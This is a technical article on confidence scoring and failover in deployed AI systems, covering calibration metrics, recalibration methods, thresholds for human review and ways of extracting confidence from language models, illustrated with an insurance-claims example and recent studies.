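# Confidence scoring and failover design for deployed AI systems: handling low-confidence outputs and keeping services available

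## Wrong answers and missing answers: the two failures and the basic design

Confidence scoring and failover help keep an AI system useful when parts of it go wrong. A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an output is to be correct, so that the people who run the system can have doubtful outputs checked. Failover moves requests from a failed component to a backup that does the same job. Both matter most in deployed systems, where customers, staff or other software depend on the outputs.

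A deployed AI system can fail its users in two ways. It can give a wrong answer, or it can fail to give a usable one because nothing comes back, the answer comes too late to matter, or a backup produces something worse than usual. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, makes much the same division for computer systems in general. It separates content failures, where the information delivered is wrong, from timing failures, where it arrives too early or too late, and classes a complete lack of output as both. It also describes degraded modes, in which a system still runs but offers only slow, limited or emergency service.

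Their scheme also separates failures by whether the user gets a warning, which matters a good deal for AI. An outage is usually obvious because the request times out or an error message appears, but a language model tends to write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A confidence score is an attempt to add a warning to failures that would otherwise have none, though it can be low for a correct output or high for a wrong one.

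The remedies for the two failures also work against each other. Withholding doubtful outputs reduces wrong answers but increases missing ones, while a weaker backup that always replies does the opposite.

### Origins

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer comes from research on character recognition. Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or smudged print as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer either assigns a loss to the consequences of each decision and minimises the expected loss, or fixes the share of characters the machine may reject and minimises errors on the rest. Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. Redundancy is an older idea, which *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by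 Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces to Dionysius Lardner. In 1834 he recommended having "separate and independent computers" (at that date, people) repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods. Builders of the first electronic computers had unreliable parts, so they ran two units and compared the results, or ran three and took a vote. John von Neumann, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon developed theories of how to make reliable circuits from less reliable components, and in 1967 Avižienis combined this masking of faults with error detection, diagnosis and recovery in the concept of a fault-tolerant system.

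### One request, step by step

Suppose a policyholder sends an insurer a claim for a broken windscreen. A model reads the claim and proposes to pay it. Another component, the scorer, gives the proposal a confidence score, say 0.93. The system acts on an output without further checking if its score is at or above a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the system pays the claim.

If the score had been 0.60, the system would have applied a fixed rule, such as asking the customer for a missing invoice, or sent the claim to a second model, usually a larger and more expensive one, or to a human reviewer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes the simplest version of this design, which has one threshold and two possible outcomes, action or human review.

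The confidence score is separate from the rule that uses it. *Confidence as Control*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues of how language-model systems use confidence, bases its whole framework on that separation. The same kind of signal can lead a system to answer, look up more documents, try another model or pass the case on. The insurer can therefore raise its threshold without retraining anything.

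Some checks can run before the model does. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart, and novelty rejection applies when the case is too unlike the training examples. A filter in front of the model can catch a novel case, such as a claim form in an unfamiliar layout, without running the model. It typically misses ambiguous cases because it has no access to the model's output. Novel cases are one symptom of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which a system was tested and those it now receives.

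The insurer can place a backup behind each component in this chain. A second copy of the model takes over when the first stops responding, and a second team of reviewers covers for an absent one. If the scorer is down and has no backup, the system must default to either failing open, which lets every claim through unchecked, or failing closed, which blocks every claim until the scorer returns.

A backup protects only against faults it does not share with the original. If two copies of a model run in one data centre, a power failure there stops both. A single fault that disables both a component and its backup is called a common cause. An identical copy also offers little protection against wrong answers, since it tends to make the same mistake on the same claim.

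### Terms that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right over a set of cases whose true answers are known. A confidence score applies to a single output and may not match accuracy. A score is well calibrated when it does match, so that about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. When Alves and Vermeersch had a small language model score its own answers, nearly all of them passed a threshold of 0.5. Of those that passed, 82% were right, compared with 80% of all its answers. The model gave high scores almost regardless of whether its answers were correct.

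A system abstains when it withholds its output, and defers when it passes a case to a person to decide. The two often occur together, but a chatbot that replies that it cannot help has abstained without deferring, and a system that shows a reviewer its proposed answer has deferred without abstaining. Papers use the terms differently. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast decision model, uses "abstention" only for an "I don't know" option that the model learns in training, and "deferral" for a threshold that the calling software applies afterwards. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) treats AI deferral as another name for selective prediction, the practice of withholding some predictions. In research on "learning to defer", as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes it, the case usually goes to a human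 expert whose own performance is part of the calculation.

Fallback and failover differ in what takes over. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *failover* as the capability to switch automatically to a redundant or standby system when the active one fails. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* contrasts this with fallback, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result. So a second copy of the insurer's model provides failover, while a smaller model or a set of hand-written rules is a fallback, usually simpler and with errors of its own.

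The distinction matters because a fallback may go for months without running. Around 2001, Amazon's web servers read shipping speeds from a cache, a local store of recent data, and fell back to querying the main database if the cache failed. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and the load locked it up. According to AWS, the site could have kept running without shipping speeds, but the whole website went down and fulfilment centres worldwide stopped.

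### The insurer's daily errors

Suppose the insurer's model reads 10,000 claims a day and gets 90% of them right. If the insurer acts on every answer, it makes 1,000 errors a day. Now suppose it sets a confidence threshold that 7,000 claims pass, and 98% of those are right. Coverage, the share of cases the system handles without referral, is 70%. Selective error, the error rate among those cases, is 2%. The other 3,000 claims go to reviewers, who correct 80% of the errors they receive. For simplicity, we assume they add no new ones.

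| | Claims | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled without referral | 7,000 | 140 | 140 |
| Referred to reviewers | 3,000 | 860 | 172 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 1,000 | 312 |

The daily total falls from 1,000 errors to 312. Much of that gain comes from the score, not just from adding reviewers. If the insurer had picked 3,000 claims at random, those claims would have contained about 300 errors. The reviewers would have corrected 240 of them, leaving a daily total of 760.

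The general formula is:

total error = coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × error after referral

For the insurer, the error rate after referral is 172 out of 3,000, or about 5.7%. The overall error rate is therefore 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.057 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1%.

Some evaluations count only the errors in automatically accepted cases. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), for example, defines risk reduction as the fall in those errors. By that measure, the insurer has cut its errors by 86%, from 1,000 to 140. The reduction is 69% if errors that survive review are also counted.

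Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use the same formula with success rates in place of error rates, and show that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a deployment. They tested 16 AI agents on 750 cases of clinical audit, in which the agent checks a patient's record against a medical standard. Two agents had almost equal accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability with human help, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other only 29.6%. These figures rest on an assumed success rate for the reviewers, a common shortcut in studies that replay old cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still meets its target. If the insurer would accept 5% total error, or 500 errors a day, its reviewers could leave 360 of the 860 errors uncorrected, so they would have to catch at least 58%.

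### How each term can fail

Selective error rises when the cases change and the threshold stays the same. Alves and Vermeersch trained a scorer on the internal states of a small language model, almost entirely with questions from one reading-comprehension dataset. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the accepted answers were right on similar held-out questions, but only 88% were right on six datasets the scorer had not seen. If the insurer's 98% fell to 95%, perhaps because a storm brought in many unusual claims, 350 errors a day would go through unreviewed instead of 140, and the scores might not reveal the change.

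An operator who notices the drop in accuracy can raise the threshold, but this reduces coverage. With accepted answers kept 95% correct, the same scorer could accept 62.1% of answers on familiar data and 20.7% on the unfamiliar datasets. A drop of the same proportion would leave the insurer's reviewers with about 7,700 claims a day, possibly far more than they have time to read.

Error after referral is probably the easiest term to get wrong, because designers often assume its value. In the familiar-data test, 43% of the answers below the 95%-accuracy threshold were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so referred cases are not a representative sample. Chatrath and colleagues warn that these cases may also be systematically harder for people. Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Of the insurer's 3,000 referred claims, 2,140 were correct before review. If reviewers wrongly overturned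 5% of those, they would add 107 errors and bring the daily total to 419.

Referring a case to a person may change how that person decides. Jabbour and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. On the cases where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time unaided and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who learned that the AI had withheld a prediction left more conditions untreated than clinicians working without AI. An estimate of reviewer error based on unaided work may therefore be too low.

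The formula leaves out missing answers because it covers only claims that receive a decision. Suppose the insurer's scorer breaks down for a day. If the system fails open, all 10,000 claims go through at 90% accuracy and the 1,000 errors return. If it fails closed and sends everything to reviewers who can handle 3,000 claims, 7,000 customers get no answer that day.

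## What makes a confidence score useful: calibration and discrimination

The insurer's threshold worked because most of the wrong answers had low scores, which is a matter of discrimination. A score can have this property without being calibrated, and vice versa. Calibration lets the insurer predict how many of the answers above a given threshold will be right.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right. Score A gives every answer 0.8. Score B gives 0.95 to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.575 to the other 400, of which 230 are right. Both scores match the observed accuracy exactly, but an operator using A can only accept all the answers or none. With B and a threshold of 0.9, the operator accepts 600 answers with an error rate of 5%, and the 400 answers sent for checking contain 170 of the 200 errors. Score C sorts the answers into the same two groups but is overconfident,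 scoring them 0.99 and 0.80.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration like this:

P(answer is correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No finite test can check calibration directly, because scores vary continuously and few answers share the same one. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins, often ten bins that are each 0.1 wide, and compute the average score and the share of correct answers in each. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the average score. Points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal, and points for an overconfident one lie below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

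Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

Score C has an ECE of 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0.575 − 0.80| = 0.114, so its scores are off by about 11 percentage points on average. Scores A and B both have an ECE of zero.

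The ECE depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose one bin holds 100 answers scored 0.82, of which 90 are right, and 100 scored 0.88, of which 80 are right. The bin's average score and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although both groups are off by 8 points. Very small bins can inflate the ECE, because chance alone produces gaps between score and accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 25 answers scored 0.8, the observed accuracy would typically miss 0.8 by about 6 points. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Kumar and colleagues had found that binning tends to make ECE understate the true miscalibration.

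One way to check whether the choice of bins affects expected calibration error (ECE) is to recalculate it with bins that each hold the same number of answers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) did this for six general-purpose language models working as content moderators, which had to flag or pass about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The worst-calibrated model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an ECE of 0.368 with equal-width bins and 0.367 with equal-sized ones, so the choice of bins does not explain its result. Another option is a smoothed version of ECE that has no bin boundaries.

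ECE also averages over different kinds of cases, a weakness that better bins do not fix. Llama's overall ECE of 0.368 combined 0.030 on harmful items with 0.730 on benign ones. The model flagged 85% of the benign items, often with high confidence. Nearly all its errors were false alarms, which neither its accuracy nor its overall ECE shows.

### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a tester lowers the threshold and plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

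Score A is the same for every answer, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Score B, 71% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones are in the upper group. A random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 61% of the time and ties with it 35% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Score C also has an AUROC of 0.78, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers.

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but an operator uses only one. As Alves and Vermeersch point out, coverage at a high accuracy target depends only on the answers with the highest scores, so two scoring methods with the same AUROC can allow very different coverage.

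### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer has a true probability q of being correct and receives a score p, its expected contribution is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

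The second term does not depend on p, so the expected Brier score is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true probability.

Applying the same algebra to groups of answers with equal scores gives Murphy's decomposition:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

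Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's score and its accuracy. Despite the name, it measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is high when the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. It depends only on the answers, so it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three scores.

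| | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Score B | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.126 |
| Score C | 0.114 | 0.78 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.147 |

Score B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.575 − 0.8)² ≈ 0.034. Anyone choosing by ECE alone would prefer Score A to Score C, although A cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones at all and C separates them as well as B does.

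The decomposition also helps in reading published Brier scores. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models, then at or near the frontier, to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, so the model's reliability error must have been at least 0.117.

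Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and a human volunteer had nearly equal Brier scores, 0.103 and 0.105, but the model got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%. Their uncertainty terms are therefore 0.143 and 0.208. Subtracting the Brier scores from these shows that resolution exceeded reliability error by about 0.04 for the model and 0.10 for the volunteer. The volunteer's stated confidence was much more informative about which answers were right. This shows that a low Brier score can come mostly from being right often, but it isn't a general comparison of people with models, because it involved only one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

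### Repairing calibration

Platt scaling and temperature scaling correct a model's confidence scores after training without changing the model. They work on the logit, the raw number the model computes before a final function turns it into a probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, that function is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns a logit of 0 into 0.5 and a logit of 3 into about 0.95.

Platt scaling has four steps:

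1. Collect a set of answers that played no part in training, and label each as right or wrong.
2. Record the logit z of each answer.
3. Find the numbers a and b for which σ(az + b) best predicts the labels. "Best" here means the lowest negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows steeply when a confident prediction is wrong.
4. Use σ(az + b) as the score for new answers.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number T, chosen in the same way. A temperature above 1 pulls confident scores towards the middle, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With two possible outcomes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

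For Score C, the best temperature is about 1.8. It changes 0.99 to 0.93 and 0.80 to 0.68, which halves the ECE to 0.057. Platt scaling has a second number to adjust and does better. With a ≈ 0.82 and b ≈ −0.84, it turns 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.80 into 0.575, so Score C becomes Score B.

Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function can correct their calibration, but it keeps the answers in the same order. AUROC therefore stays the same, and so does every available combination of coverage and selective error. A threshold of 0.9 on the repaired Score C accepts the same 600 answers that a threshold of 0.97 accepted before. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that if accuracy never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold removes all the loss from miscalibration without any rescaling. The operator needs labelled answers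 either way, to fit the new scores or to find the right threshold.

All six of Hu's moderators were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or ranking, so the benefit of human review stayed the same. When reviewers took the less confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest ECE in Hu's main ranking, it was still 24.7%.

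When a model chooses among three or more options, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. It never changes the top option for a given case, because it divides all the logits by the same number. Suppose a model gives one case probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and almost zero, and another case 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.47, so the first case now ranks higher. An operator with such a model should measure AUROC again after scaling.

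Improving calibration is useful even when it doesn't change how outputs are ranked. With calibrated scores, an operator can set a threshold at a chosen probability of being correct and can compare scores from different models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) compares calibrated scores to estimate which of several models is most likely to be right on a given problem.

### What researchers have found since 2017

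Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular. Research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks, but the deeper networks of the 2010s were more accurate and badly overconfident. In their tests, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the small labelled set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

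The researchers attributed overconfidence to continued training after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. At that point, the network can reduce its training penalty further only by moving its probabilities closer to 1. The same paper linked overconfidence to larger networks and weaker regularisation (constraints that limit how closely a model fits its training data), though the researchers did not claim to have shown that these caused it.

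The trend did not continue in image recognition. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the standard building block of earlier networks. Model size and the amount of training data did not fully explain the difference, which suggests that a network's architecture strongly affects its calibration.

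Much of the miscalibration in language models arises after the main training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.137. The tuned models were also, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, depending on the confidence measure.

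Calibration also varies with the type of question. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483 on logic questions when it stated its confidence before solving them, while calibration errors on trivia were lower. Solving the problem first did not always help. On logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The fall in AUROC is more serious because no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can reverse it. An operator who fits one temperature to a mixture of trivia and logic will probably leave both miscalibrated.

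### Does calibration make a score safe to act on?

The case for relying on a calibrated score runs as follows:

1. The costs of an error and of a review determine how likely an answer must be to be right before it is worth accepting unchecked. If a wrong payment costs the insurer £100 and a review costs £10 and always finds the error, that probability is 0.90.
2. If the score is calibrated, 90% of the answers scored 0.90 are right.
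3. So each answer scored 0.90 or higher has at least a 90% chance of being right.
4. The insurer can therefore safely accept every answer above the threshold.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, when costs are fixed and the decision is yes-or-no, applying the cost-based threshold to a calibrated score is the best rule that uses only the score. But the insurer usually knows more about a claim than its score, and the third step applies a group's average to each of its members.

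Suppose that Score B's upper group of 600 answers includes 60 claims with foreign-language invoices, and that these 60 claims account for 24 of the group's 30 errors. The system gets 60% of them right and almost 99% of the other 540. Score B is still perfectly calibrated because the group as a whole is 95% right, but the insurer accepts all 60 foreign-language claims unchecked, with an error rate of 40%.

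*PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tested a multilingual model that sends customer messages to the right department. The model was right on 77% of messages across 12 languages, but on only 63% of those in Indic scripts such as Tamil and Devanagari. A confidence score that matched the overall accuracy would be 14 points too high for the Indic-script messages.

Hidden subgroups cause the most harm when the average accuracy of answers with the same score is close to the threshold. If answers scored 0.90 are an even mix of answers that are 99% and 81% likely to be right, a threshold of 0.90 treats half of them wrongly. If answers scored 0.50 are a mix of 40% and 60%, the same threshold correctly sends them all to review.

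Common measures do not detect this well. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested nine methods of correcting a model's scores for hate-speech detection, using six models and 14 datasets. Calibration errors, Brier score and AUROC explained at most 20% of the variation in how much these methods improved decisions. An estimate that accounted for the costs, the threshold and hidden subgroups explained 83% of the variation in how much fine-tuning improved them. One remedy is to calibrate separately within subgroups, an approach related to multicalibration, but small subgroups may have too few labelled cases to measure accuracy.

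The argument also holds only if every error costs the same. If wrongly refusing a large claim costs the insurer £10,000 and a review still costs £10, accepting a refusal unchecked is worthwhile only when the score is above 0.999. A score of 0.95 may be calibrated in both cases, but a threshold of 0.90 would allow large-claim refusals with that score to go unchecked, and each error would cost a hundred times as much.

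The same problem can reverse a ranking of models. OLMo was better calibrated than Llama, with an ECE of 0.127 compared with 0.368, but it missed 54% of harmful content while Llama missed 8%. Hu compares moderators by a cost that combines false alarms and misses. If half the content is harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the cost per item is 2.75 for OLMo and 0.81 for Llama.

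### What rescaling cannot recover

A score may also leave out information that would identify the errors. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose answers all receive a confidence score of 0.8. 80% of the answers are right, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, but anyone who looks for unit conversions can predict every error.

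They divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = noise + hidden information + mapping error

Noise is the randomness that remains even when a predictor uses all the available information about the question and answer. Hidden information is the variation in the chance of being correct among answers with the same score. Mapping error is the gap between each score and the accuracy of the answers that have it, and it is the only part that rescaling can change. If the model had scored all its answers at 0.9, its Brier score would have been 0.17. Rescaling to 0.8, the model's actual accuracy, would reduce that to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 would all be hidden information because the errors are predictable from the available information. If the errors were unpredictable, it would all be noise. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score would be the same in both cases, even though a better score could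 find every error when the errors are predictable and none when they are not.

To see how much real scores leave out, Dey and colleagues trained predictors that used the internal states of four small language models as well as their confidence scores. They then reduced each predictor's output to an order-preserving rescaling of the original score. On yes-or-no reading questions, this worsened the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On science questions, the loss was clear for only one model. So the original scores often left out useful information, but the loss was not always measurable.

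The RADAR procedure tests a new score before it is used. It first repairs the score, using a separate predictor of correctness when the new cases have no labels. In six tests on changed questions, this repair had 4.9% to 16.4% lower squared error than one fitted to the old labels, but using the separate predictor directly did better in all six. RADAR then adopts the repair only if labelled answers from the new cases give strong evidence that it reduces the Brier score. Finally, an audit checks whether features of the questions and answers still predict the errors. The audit can find only patterns that its chosen features reveal, so a dangerous subgroup may remain even if the audit finds nothing.

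Even a small repair to confidence scores can change many decisions. In a test on harder mathematics problems, a review cost a tenth as much as a wrong acceptance, so the threshold was 0.90. Refitting one model's scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the threshold, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. In a separate comparison, where both methods used the same number of labelled answers, choosing a threshold on the original score gave a lower average cost than choosing one on the repaired score in 23 of 24 settings. An operator considering a repair should therefore compare errors and review workload at the threshold in use, as well as the change in ECE or Brier score.

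## Ways of getting a confidence score from a language model

Rescaling a confidence score can't add information to it, so operators first have to choose where the score comes from. Language models don't produce the probability that their text is correct as they write it. Operators have to estimate it from the probabilities behind the words, a number the model states when asked, comparisons among several answers, or a separate predictor that learns from past mistakes. The choice often depends on access, since a company that runs an open model on its own machines can read everything inside it, while a customer of a closed model may receive only the text.

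### Why token probabilities fall short

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far, and picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

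One confidence score is the probability that the model would write exactly the words in its answer. Suppose an insurer's model, given a windscreen claim, would write "Pay the claim" 40% of the time, "Approve payment" 30%, "Refuse" 20% and "Request the invoice" 10%. The two answers that mean payment have a combined probability of 70%, but neither scores above 40% on its own. Length also lowers the score, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1.

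Even the 70% measures only what the model tends to write. A model that has learned a common misconception may give it a very high probability.

The problem of wording disappears when the answer is a single token from a short list. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four numbered options and read the probability of the number it chose. After temperature scaling on separate questions, these probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. An operator who can turn a decision into a choice among fixed labels, such as pay, refuse or refer, may therefore get a good score with little extra work.

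### Averaging the token probabilities

For longer answers, the usual correction is a geometric mean, which removes the direct penalty for length:

score = exp( (1/N) × sum of log P(token) ), where N is the number of tokens

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a product of 0.22 and a geometric mean of 0.68. If the model adds 16 tokens of routine explanation at 0.99 each, the geometric mean rises to 0.92, although the doubtful token, perhaps the amount to pay, still has a probability of 0.3.

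Alves and Vermeersch measured this dilution. They had Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 test questions, of which it got 81% right. Each reply had one field for the short answer and another for a detailed version. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the short answer alone and 0.64 when averaged over the whole reply. Anyone using this score therefore needs a reply format that fixes where the answer appears.

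The score costs next to nothing when the service returns token probabilities. Many closed services do not.

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct, either in the same reply or in a follow-up question. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the scores are coarse. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, mostly round numbers, and one value dominated each model's scores. If half of the answers score 95, no threshold can separate them, so an operator has to accept or refuse that whole half. The models with the most concentrated scores also tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

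The scores often cluster near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked leading models for their confidence in an agentic question-answering test. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or above, with an average of 98.4, and 81% of those 118 were right. A threshold of 90 would have sent the other five answers to review. Four of those five were wrong, so low scores did help identify errors, but another 22 wrong answers would have passed.

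Whether a current model is overconfident depends heavily on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models it tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

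On research mathematics the result was very different. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of being able to prove or disprove. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.092 for stating 10.3% every time. Choosing problems by a high score makes overconfidence more likely, because it favours the ones the model has overrated, but a confidence threshold selects outputs in the same way.

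Models also differ from each other on a single task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models name the author of a piece of writing and state their confidence:

| | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Share of answers stated at 25% or more | Right answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 28.7% | 52.8% |
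| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much worse, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%. The last column matters most to an operator. With a threshold of 25%, selective error would be about 13% for Fable and 47% for Gemini 4 Carbon. An operator who replaced Fable with Gemini 4 Carbon and kept the same threshold would accept nearly the same share of answers, but the error rate among them would more than triple.

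Newer models seem to be getting better at this. In the multiple-choice test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the Brier score of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6, partly because the model answered more questions correctly. Calibration improved only between 4.5 and 4.6, with an ECE of 0.124 in 4.1, 0.141 in 4.5 and 0.069 in 4.6.

Better calibration may not make confidence scores better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal et al., 2026) collected answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks. On 1,953 test answers, the models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.034 but left the AUROC at 0.610, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

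### A second model as judge

Another option is to send the question, any source documents and the answer to a second model, and ask it how likely the answer is to be correct. This method needs only text, but it adds a model call, which takes longer if the second model reasons before giving a number.

Published results for judge models are mostly poor. The judge in Alves and Vermeersch's test had to write a short reason before giving its probability, yet it used 13 distinct values across all 10,705 answers and had an AUROC of 0.72. That judge was the same small model that wrote the answers, so the result is little evidence of how stronger judges would perform. On the newer models' answers that Hayes and colleagues collected, a judge had an AUROC of 0.532, barely better than chance. Those questions were hard by design, and a judge that could not have answered a question itself has little basis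 for scoring the answer.

In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article and stated their confidence. The newer models' true-or-false verdicts matched their stated confidence more closely than the older models' did. This lets an operator set a threshold on the confidence score without contradicting the verdict, although a judge may be consistent and wrong. A judge from the same family as the model it evaluates is also likely to share that model's misconceptions.

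Some developers now build small models just for such decisions. These models return a probability in a single pass without writing any text. One of them, Laya, had an AUROC of 0.74 in Alves and Vermeersch's test, ranking answers slightly better than the judge. Jev, a commercial model, reached 0.666 on the text-only part of Hayes and colleagues' test.

### Agreement among samples

A model that knows an answer should give it again when asked again. To turn this into a score, the system proceeds as follows:

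1. Generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning, usually with another model deciding which ones match.
3. Take the share of answers in the largest group as the score, or compute the entropy of the groups.

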